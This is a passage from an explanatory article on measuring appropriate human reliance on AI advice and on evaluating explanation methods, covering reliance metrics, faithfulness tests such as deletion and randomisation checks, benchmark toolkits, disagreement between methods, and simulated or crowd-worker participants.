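The traditional view leaves out the first column, so it counts 58 orders as appropriate reliance for both analysts, even though they would have got those orders right without advice.

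Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 to correct this. It leaves four rows unlabelled because advice can correct or mislead a person only when exactly one of them, the person or the AI, is right. This works well when there are two options. With four, a person may choose A and the AI may recommend B when the answer is C. If the person then switches to B, the appropriateness view doesn't count the switch.

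Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view, also in 2023, to describe how strongly AI influences a person, for better or worse. It labels all eight rows, but some of its terms conflict with ordinary usage. For example, when an analyst follows AI advice that corrects her mistake, the label is "beneficial over-reliance", although she was right to follow the advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

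Schemmer and colleagues turned the four labelled rows into two rates:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions corrected by following right advice / all cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept against wrong advice / all cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) interprets a low RAIR as under-reliance and a low RSR as over-reliance. A has a RAIR of 22/22 = 1 and an RSR of 0/12 = 0. B has a RAIR of 16/22 = 0.73 and an RSR of 6/12 = 0.5. Despite their identical scores, A never resists the AI, whereas B sometimes does but also rejects some good advice.

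The two rates don't show which analyst makes better decisions. Averaging them would give A 0.50 and B 0.61, although both get 80 orders right. RAIR covers 22 cases here and RSR only 12, so each RSR case counts for more in the average. The sizes of the two groups depend on how accurate the person and the AI are and on the mix of cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two rates to study what happens when some outcomes are much more common than others. If the AI is accurate and the experiment is short, a participant may see only one or two cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong. If she sees none, her RSR is 0/0, which is undefined.

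*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the rates by dividing RAIR by 1 − RSR. This ratio is how many times more likely a person is to follow contradictory advice when it is right than when it is wrong. For A it is 1, because she follows all advice. For B it is 0.73/0.5, or about 1.45, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios instead. Their measure of automation bias divides the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. Each of these odds is a count divided by the number of remaining cases, so for B the measure is (6/94) / (6/94) = 1. For A the formula divides by zero, because she never kept a right answer against wrong advice.

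With two separate rates, researchers can tell whether an explanation helps people choose when to follow advice or just makes them more compliant. According to Casolin and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting important features raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR. In their own experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that feature-based, example-based or combined explanations improved any form of reliance over advice alone. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret, but they were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

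A single overall rate can hide this difference, because when an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scored appropriate reliance across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. Written explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its inputs into one recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But participants overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI also did not detectably depend on whether it was right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

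### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two abilities, knowing how often to follow the AI and knowing when to follow it. It can also lead to contradictory advice. Suppose a third analyst, C, starts with the same first decisions but switches to the AI's answer on only 11 of the 22 orders where the AI is right and 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. She gets 75 right, five fewer than the AI alone, so she would do better by always following it. Yet 14 of her 25 errors come from accepting wrong advice, so a researcher who counted errors in the usual way would conclude that she mainly relied on the AI too much.

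To avoid this, Guo, Wu and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final decision follows the AI, given that the AI disagreed with her first judgement. In the fraud example, this equals the switch fraction, which is 100% for A and 65% for B. The appropriate reliance level is that of an ideal agent who sees the case, the person's judgement and the AI's advice, and chooses the judgement or the advice, whichever is more likely to be right. A person over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal agent's and under-relies if it is lower.

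They then calculate how much each kind of mistake costs. The calculation uses the rational baseline (here the better of the person alone and the AI alone), the rational benchmark (the ideal agent's score) and a third figure, which is the best score an ideal agent could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. That agent would use her limited number of switches on the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage. The two losses are:

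Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − person's actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

If the ideal agent can always tell whether the human or the AI is right, she gets every order right except the 8 that both get wrong, so the benchmark is 92. The baseline is 80, the AI's score.

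| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance level | 34/34 = 100% | 22/34 = 65% |
| Best score at that level | 80 | 92 |
| Reliance loss | 12/12 = 100% | 0/12 = 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 0/12 = 0% | 12/12 = 100% |

The ideal agent follows the AI in 22 of the 34 disagreements. B also follows it in 22, so her level of reliance is right and her whole loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. An agent who must always follow the AI can't score more than 80, so A's whole loss comes from relying too much. A may need a reason to overrule the AI at all, while B may need help deciding when to overrule it.

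But the loss figures don't measure how skilled the analysts are. A's discrimination loss is zero because she always switches and so never chooses which advice to follow. If she did choose, she might do no better than B. B's 100% doesn't mean that she can't tell good advice from bad, either. If she had switched on 22 of the 34 disagreements at random, she would have scored about 76.5 on average, so her choices gave her about 3.5 more correct decisions than chance. It would be useful to report this random-switching score as well.

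The results also depend on the benchmark of 92. If nothing in an order's details showed which of the two was right, the ideal agent would always follow the AI, the benchmark would fall to 80, and A would have made no mistakes. She would still have accepted 20 pieces of wrong advice. Fok and Weld use the term "outcome-graded" for measures that count those 20. Like Hullman and colleagues, they prefer to judge decisions by expected performance, with measures they call "strategy-graded". Guo, Wu and colleagues provide a way to calculate such a measure, but their method needs a credible estimate of what the ideal agent could have known.

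### An experiment with evenly matched people and AI

The distinction between the two losses matters for one of the best-known experiments on explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help. To make complementary performance a realistic possibility, they chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

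| Task | Cases | AI alone | People alone, in pilot studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Which of four answers to this logic question is right? | 20 | 65% | 67% |

The logic questions came from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct review, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, would not earn them either bonus. After each case, they learned whether they had been right.

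One group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the first type of explanation used LIME to highlight the words that most supported the recommended answer. The second also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. A third, adaptive type showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. Another group saw adaptive explanations in which one of the researchers had picked out a phrase for each side, to test whether better explanations would help.

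No automated method gave reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers condensed the book's explanation of each right answer and wrote a similar argument for each wrong one. Participants saw the argument for whichever answer the AI chose. These arguments contained no information about how the model worked, so they tested only the effect of a plausible argument for the AI's answer.

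Advice with a confidence score produced complementary performance on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, participants given this advice scored 89%, compared with 82% for people working alone in the main study and 84% for the AI. Advice improved accuracy over working alone by a relative 20.1% on the logic questions, but only 2.2% on the book reviews. None of the explanations significantly improved on advice with confidence. Participants shown one-sided highlights scored 88% on the beer reviews, and the sample size and spread of scores make a true gain of more than about one percentage point from those highlights unlikely.

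This near-zero average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had increased "blind trust". On the book reviews, however, one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but not enough to improve their overall accuracy.

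Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. In a sample of 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI, 138 mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the review.

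Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions. They agreed that explanations brought no significant improvement, and they found that participants in every condition relied on the AI more than the ideal agent would have. But this over-reliance lowered their scores very little. An ideal agent who followed the AI as often as participants did would have scored almost as well as one free to choose how often to follow it. Most of the gap between participants and the benchmark was discrimination loss, which means they followed the AI on the wrong questions. Like analyst B, they would have gained little from a general warning to trust the AI less. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of only describing how it reached its answer.

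The reanalysis rests on two approximations. Bansal and colleagues showed the advice from the start, so participants never gave a first answer, and Guo, Wu and colleagues had to model one from the distribution of people's answers to each question. The modelled answer may differ from what a particular participant would have chosen, which makes it harder to tell when that participant relied on the AI. The benchmark is also set high, because their formal description of the task lets the ideal agent see the question, and with only 20 questions the agent could learn from the data which answer to each was right. A benchmark that is too high makes discrimination loss look larger. When Guo, Wu and colleagues grouped similar signals to limit this effect, discrimination was still the main source of loss. The finding that over-reliance caused little loss is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the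 discrimination loss is less certain.

They also applied the method to Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. Participants who saw heatmaps and participants who read that the AI was about 87% accurate had similar reliance losses, but the second group had a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review and couldn't show which labels were wrong. The figure may have helped people decide when their own impression was strong enough to overrule the AI.

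### What recent studies measure

Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, found 729 results and kept 22 peer-reviewed papers. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The number of studies using each behavioural measure was as follows.

| Measure | Studies |
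|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first decision differed from the advice | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. A study that reports only over-reliance can make an intervention look successful when it has simply led people to ignore the AI. If analyst A stopped looking at the advice, her over-reliance would fall from 100% to 40%, but her score would also fall, from 80 to 70. Her over-reliance would not fall below 40% because she would still make the 8 errors she shares with the AI.

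The review cannot show how common good measures are across the field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even in this selected group, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a working model. Simulation lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, but people may find a real model's mistakes easier or harder to distinguish from correct advice than simulated mistakes.

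Nearly all of these measures also assume that each case has one right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that this assumption often fails for generative AI, whose output can be partly right, or useful to one reader and not another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes the same point about personal and moral advice. Researchers can still measure whether people follow such advice, but they cannot sort the cases into the eight combinations without first agreeing on what counts as a good answer.

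### How the protocol affects the measurement

Of the 22 studies, 20 used a sequential protocol and four a concurrent one, so at least two used both. The sequential protocol is popular because it records a first decision, which researchers need to measure switching, weight of advice, RAIR, RSR and the reliance level. Without a first decision, they can still calculate agreement, accuracy and the traditional rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

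Researchers can recover some of this by randomly assigning a separate group to decide the same cases alone, as Bansal and colleagues did. Comparing the groups shows how the advice changes average accuracy on each case, including cases where the AI is wrong, but not which individuals changed their minds. If 60% of each group gets a question right, the advice may have had no effect, or it may have corrected some people and misled just as many others.

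Giving a first answer may also affect the measures. If people defend an answer once they have committed to it, their RAIR will fall and their RSR will rise. They may also think harder about the case before the advice can influence them. In a concurrent protocol, the advice can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Bansal and colleagues suspected this in their experiment. On the reviews, where the highlights lay over the text, participants more often described the AI's answer as their starting point. On the logic questions, where the advice appeared in a separate panel, they more often used it to check an answer they had already reached. The tasks also differed in difficulty and type of explanation, so the layout may not be the reason.

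Fogliato and colleagues tested this more directly by asking crowd workers to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group worked under a concurrent protocol and the other under a sequential one, in which they answered first. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seemed to bring the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose when to rely. This is weak evidence, partly because Guo, Wu and colleagues report the opposite effect on reliance loss in their appendix, yet write that the appendix results support the main analysis.

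The choice of protocol also affects how far a result applies to real work. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who must solve each case before seeing the advice can't use it to save time, which is often why an organisation wants the system. If the merchant's fraud analysts had a high RSR in a sequential experiment, this might be partly because the protocol made them think before they saw the score, which they normally see at once. Experimenters can check for this by randomly assigning participants to each protocol and comparing the groups' final accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, since neither comparison requires a first answer.

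## Tests without human participants

Measuring reliance requires data on people's decisions, which is slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore usually compare explanation methods with scores that software calculates from the model and the explanation alone. Most of these scores are meant to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the tester has to replace it with a value such as zero or the feature's average. Researchers usually call this replacement the baseline, but "fill-in value" avoids confusion with the rational baseline.

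Suppose a simplified fraud model gives every order 240 points and adds more for three features:

| Feature | This order | Average order | Points per unit | Points for this order | Points above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | $900 | $800 | 0.2 | 180 | 20 |
| Distance between billing and shipping addresses | 600 km | 100 km | 0.2 | 120 | 100 |
| Failed payment attempts | 2 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

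This order scores 600 and the average order 420. A method called Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it. It produces the fifth column, so it ranks order value first, then distance, then failed attempts. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average and produces the last column, so it ranks distance first, then failed attempts, then order value. The deletion test gives these results:

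| Fill-in value | Ranking from | After one deletion | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Gradient × Input | 420 | 300 | 240 | 320 |
| Zero | SHAP | 480 | 420 | 240 | 380 |
| Average order | Gradient × Input | 580 | 480 | 420 | 493 |
| Average order | SHAP | 500 | 440 | 420 | 453 |

A lower average counts as more faithful, so Gradient × Input ranks higher if the tester fills in zeros, and SHAP ranks higher if the tester fills in average values. Both methods describe the model correctly. Their rankings change because Gradient × Input compares the order with an empty order, while SHAP compares it with a typical order.

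*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models in general. With zeros as the fill-in, Gradient × Input is among the best possible methods. If the tester adds random noise to the features instead, the best methods include the plain gradient, which ignores the feature's value. The paper also reports deletion tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, in which the ranking changed markedly with the fill-in.

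An insertion test works in reverse, starting with only fill-in values and restoring the most important features first, so a faithful explanation should make the output rise quickly. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much more stable but don't consider them more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the model's training images, so the test may mainly reward methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Fill-ins that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images. Picard and colleagues propose a fill-in computed from the model itself, which reduces this conflict but doesn't eliminate it. Another approach, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model without the deleted features, but this requires access to the model and its training data.

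### Stability, randomisation and planted causes

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. The tester might raise the order value from $900 to $905, generate the explanation again and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Pinto and Paquette regard stability as a prerequisite for faithfulness and perhaps the only quality that tests without people can measure effectively. But even a method that printed the same list for every order would get a perfect score. A faithful explanation may also have to be unstable. If the model added 100 points to every order above $902, the explanation should change abruptly at that point.

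A randomisation check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). As Picard and colleagues describe it, the tester gradually replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, or trains a model on random labels, and generates the explanations again. If a heatmap hardly changes, it depends on the image and not on what the model has learned. The check can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still be inaccurate.

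The remaining approach uses artificial data in which researchers choose the features that determine the outcome. They train a model on the data and check whether the explanation names those features. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in earlier versions of this test. Suppose fraud depends only on whether the address is new, but orders to new addresses nearly always come from new devices. A model could learn to use the device instead and still be accurate. The test would then penalize an explanation that correctly named the device. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the features independent, and they prove that any accurate model must then use the features that determine the outcome.

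Features in real data are rarely independent, so success on this test may not carry over to real data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP scored 0.63 on a rank-based measure of faithfulness for house prices but 0.29 for wine quality, where the inputs were 11 correlated chemical measurements. LIME's score fell from 0.71 to 0.31. Random attributions score about zero on this measure. The two datasets differ in other ways, so correlation may not explain the whole drop.

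### Toolkits and leaderboards

Several software packages combine these tests. OpenXAI includes six feature-attribution methods, a control that assigns importance at random, seven real datasets and an artificial dataset. It scores faithfulness and stability, and checks whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women. Developers can add their own methods to its public leaderboards. Agarwal and colleagues describe Quantus, an earlier package, as a collection of scores without a leaderboard. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) presents another tool for comparing post-hoc attribution methods on a large scale.

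Developers of new methods use similar comparisons to support their claims. *VARSHAP* (2025) introduces a variant of SHAP and ranks it against existing methods on a mix of faithfulness, robustness and complexity scores. Two versions of the new method ranked among the best, as did an established version of SHAP. Such an overall ranking depends on which scores it includes and how much weight each one gets. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of unit tests, most scores only show how a method performs relative to its competitors, because the true attributions are unknown.

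OpenXAI's results show how much the choice of score can matter. The table covers logistic regression models on two credit datasets. The first score is the share of the most important features that match the answer key, and the second measures instability on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Match with answer key, HELOC data (higher is better) | Instability, German Credit data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
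| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | −0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 8.87 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 9.59 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 10.01 |
| Random | 0.149 | 12.84 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, ties for first place on one score and does poorly on the other, while Gradient × Input does the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues report the same pattern when they average over all their datasets.

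SHAP appears little better than a random list at finding the important features, probably because the answer key seems to consist of the model's own weights. In a logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the weights, so the plain gradient gets a perfect score by construction. In the simplified fraud model, order value and distance have the same weight per unit, so they would be equally important under such a key. But distance did five times as much as order value to raise this order above the average, and SHAP measures that contribution.

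### Why faithfulness scores conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria apply to explanations that name a set of features, R:

Comprehensiveness = score with all features − score with all features except R

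Sufficiency = score with all features − score with only R

An explanation that identifies a set of features counts as more faithful if its comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model's score depends on those features, or if its sufficiency is low, meaning those features alone nearly reproduce the score.

Suppose a second fraud model starts at 300 points. It adds 200 if the address is new, the connection is foreign, or both, and it adds 100 if the order is large. An order with all three features scores 600. One explanation names the new address and another names the size of the order.

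| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New address | 500 | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Large order | 400 | 200 | 500 | 100 |

The address is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the size of the order is better by comprehensiveness. The right choice depends on the user. An analyst may want to know which single feature raised the score most, which is the address. A customer who wants a lower score needs to know about the size of the order, because using her old address would not lower the score while the connection is still foreign.

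The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that assign a number to each feature. The tester changes the inputs at random, uses these numbers to predict the change in the model's output, and averages the squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that all three criteria are reasonable versions of a requirement that is not fully defined, so evaluators must justify their choice of criterion by what the explanation claims and how people will use it.

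Comparisons on real models confirm that the choice of score matters, although they differ on how much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work by Tomsett and colleagues in which one score often ranked a method highest and another ranked it lowest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a score that builds a predictor from the explanations and tests it on new cases, and found that it agreed moderately with existing scores. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the new score's ranking of four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with a common faithfulness score and 0.43 with infidelity. With only four methods, rankings correlated at that level can easily put different methods first.

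### The disagreement problem

Explanation methods also contradict one another on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

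Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists. In the first fraud example, Gradient × Input ranks order value first and distance second, while SHAP ranks distance first and failed attempts second. Feature agreement for the top two features is 1/2 because both lists include distance, but rank agreement is zero because its position differs. The other measures compare whether features push the output in the same direction, or how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

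Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down a place. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 for the plain gradient and Gradient × Input. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels.

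Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of these conflicts arise because the methods calculate different things, as Gradient × Input and SHAP do in the fraud example. Both lists may then be correct, but an analyst who sees only one doesn't know that. One list would lead her to check the value of the order and the other to check the distance between the addresses. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could spare users some confusion, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong, so their faithfulness still has to be tested.

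### What a faithful explanation can and cannot do

A method could pass every test of faithfulness and still not improve decisions. If the fraud model wrongly flags a customer who has moved house, "new shipping address" faithfully explains the flag. The same explanation appears when the model correctly flags fraud, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell the two cases apart. An explanation can also be faithful but too complicated to follow, which is why Pinto and Paquette require explanations to be intelligible as well.

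Unfaithful explanations can raise people's accuracy, as Lai and Tan's random heatmaps did. Guo and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve people's understanding.

Some benchmarks instead compare explanations with what people consider important. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to outline the area that mattered most for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. They compared these outlines with LIME's explanations of an image classifier. Only 39% of the area LIME highlighted fell within the human outlines, and LIME's highlights covered 58% of the outlined area. Mohseni and Ragan treat the low overlap as a weakness of LIME. But if the classifier used the background to recognise a cat, highlighting the background was correct.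 Developers who optimised for this score could end up hiding the model's mistakes.

An explanation must be faithful when someone uses it as evidence about the model. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to find and remove a misleading feature. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, lenders who turn down an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and an explanation that named the wrong ones would defeat the purpose of the rule.

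### Algorithms as simulated users

Researchers can test an explanation by training an algorithm to do the user's task with it, instead of scoring the explanation itself. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call this a SimEval. They first create a set of questions with known answers, each with the material a human participant would see, including the explanation. They train a machine-learning model on some of the questions and test it on the rest. They repeat this with different explanations to see which ones contain information that helps answer the questions.

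Chen and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, the user predicts the model's output. In the second, the user says whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, the user judges whether the model's training data contained an error. The researchers had introduced one by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowd workers for each condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions.

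| Task | Material | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
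| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(Anchors explains a prediction with a simple rule, and an additive model is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature.)

When the algorithm did much better with one explanation method than another, people did too. In the second task, both did much better with LIME than with SHAP. LIME estimates how the output changes as a feature changes. A positive SHAP value doesn't show this, because it compares the feature's present value with the average. Small differences in the algorithm's scores were less informative. The algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the difference among people was not statistically significant. The algorithm was also far more accurate than people in every task, so its scores don't predict how accurate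 people will be. LIME was the best method in the second task but clearly worse than SHAP in the third, which is a reason to doubt any ranking of methods that ignores the task.

All three tasks were about the model, whereas a fraud analyst has to judge the order. In line with Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1, a SimEval on the analyst's task could show no benefit from the words "new shipping address", even if they prompted real analysts to look for a reported move. The simulated users also had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiments didn't measure reliance. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out human biases because they intend the method to help researchers choose explanations for a study with people, not to replace that study.

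### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions and explanations as a person, without special training for the task. Guo and colleagues used one, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to simulate decisions in an audit of other AI models. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. In each test, one of these two models continued a piece of text, and Qwen3-14B had to judge from the continuation whether that model was toxic.

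The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of content. Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each feature from texts that activated it. It then made its judgements either without descriptions or with descriptions of the one to five most important features.

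Explanations with one or two features did not improve Qwen3-14B's accuracy on average. Three features raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4 (95% confidence interval 3 to 5). The first three features already contained nearly all the information useful to an ideal agent, so Guo and colleagues infer that Qwen3-14B did not extract all the useful information from the explanations.

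Even the small gain may not come entirely from the explanations. Qwen3-14B was assigned the role of "model security analyst" only when it was also given the features. The test also had no placebo, such as descriptions of randomly chosen features. Because no people did the task, the result cannot show whether the explanations would help a human auditor.

Before using language models in place of people, researchers would need to test both on the same cases, with and without explanations. The simulated participants would have to match people in average accuracy, in how often they follow right and wrong advice, and in how explanations change those rates. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because people can score the same and rely on the AI very differently, as analysts A and B did. The cases should be new, because a language model's training data may include the results of published experiments.

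### Screening methods before an experiment

Tests without people can still keep organisers from spending money on methods that have little chance of working. The first step is to calculate the theoretic value, which shows whether the task leaves any room for improvement. A method meant to show the model's reasons should then pass a randomisation check and find planted causes more reliably than a random list. If users need to answer a question about the model, a simulated user should also do clearly better with the explanation than without it. Organisers should set the pass marks in advance and repeat deletion tests with several fill-in values, rejecting a method only if it does badly with all of them.

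The methods that pass should go on to the experiment unranked. Their order could change with the fill-in value, the definition of faithfulness or the task, and Chen and colleagues' results support conclusions only about large differences between methods.

A benchmark should not apply faithfulness tests to similar past cases or statements of the AI's accuracy, because these can help people make decisions without revealing how the model works. It should also exempt placebo explanations, which ought to fail the tests but are still needed in the experiment.

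## Experiments with lay participants, and what simplified tasks leave out

Researchers usually test an explanation method first on lay participants recruited online. A crowd worker can finish such an experiment in ten minutes for a few dollars, but only if the researchers simplify the task. Some replace the decision with a proxy task, while others choose a decision that anybody can make, such as finding the way out of a maze. Either change can affect which explanation looks best.

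### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision, using the same 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates the AI classed as similar, and participants had to work out what these had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake by the AI. For example, one list named avocado and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

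In the proxy task, participants knew the true fat content and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. The analysis covered 183 crowd workers, who each saw similar plates as explanations in one half of the session and ingredient lists in the other. In the decision task, 102 workers judged the fat content themselves: 18 without the AI, 19 with only the AI's answer, and 65 with the AI's answer and an explanation, again of a different kind in each half.

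| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

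Participants rated the similar plates higher in the proxy task and the ingredient lists higher in the decision task, so a developer who relied on ratings would have chosen a different explanation depending on the task. But in the decision task, people caught significantly more of the AI's errors with the similar plates, even though they trusted and liked them less. The proxy scores did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and obtained the same main results.

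The two tasks' results differed less on performance than on ratings. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task, so the proxy scores were misleading only about what happens when the AI is wrong. This is still a serious gap, because catching errors is a main reason for having a person make the final decision.

Participants who saw explanations also made more correct decisions than those with AI-only support, 74% against 68%. This result is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test appears to have treated every answer as independent although each participant gave 24. The AI-only group had only 19 people. People working alone were right 46% of the time, so following the AI on every plate would have made them about as accurate as the participants who saw explanations.

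Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. The proxy task required participants to study the explanation, and they preferred the similar plates because the ingredient lists were more demanding. In the decision task, they could accept the AI's answer and skip the explanation, so they may have found a list of ingredients impressive without examining it.

A follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a laboratory while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had. Describing their reasoning may have made them study the explanations more closely. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use explanations, can change how they use them.

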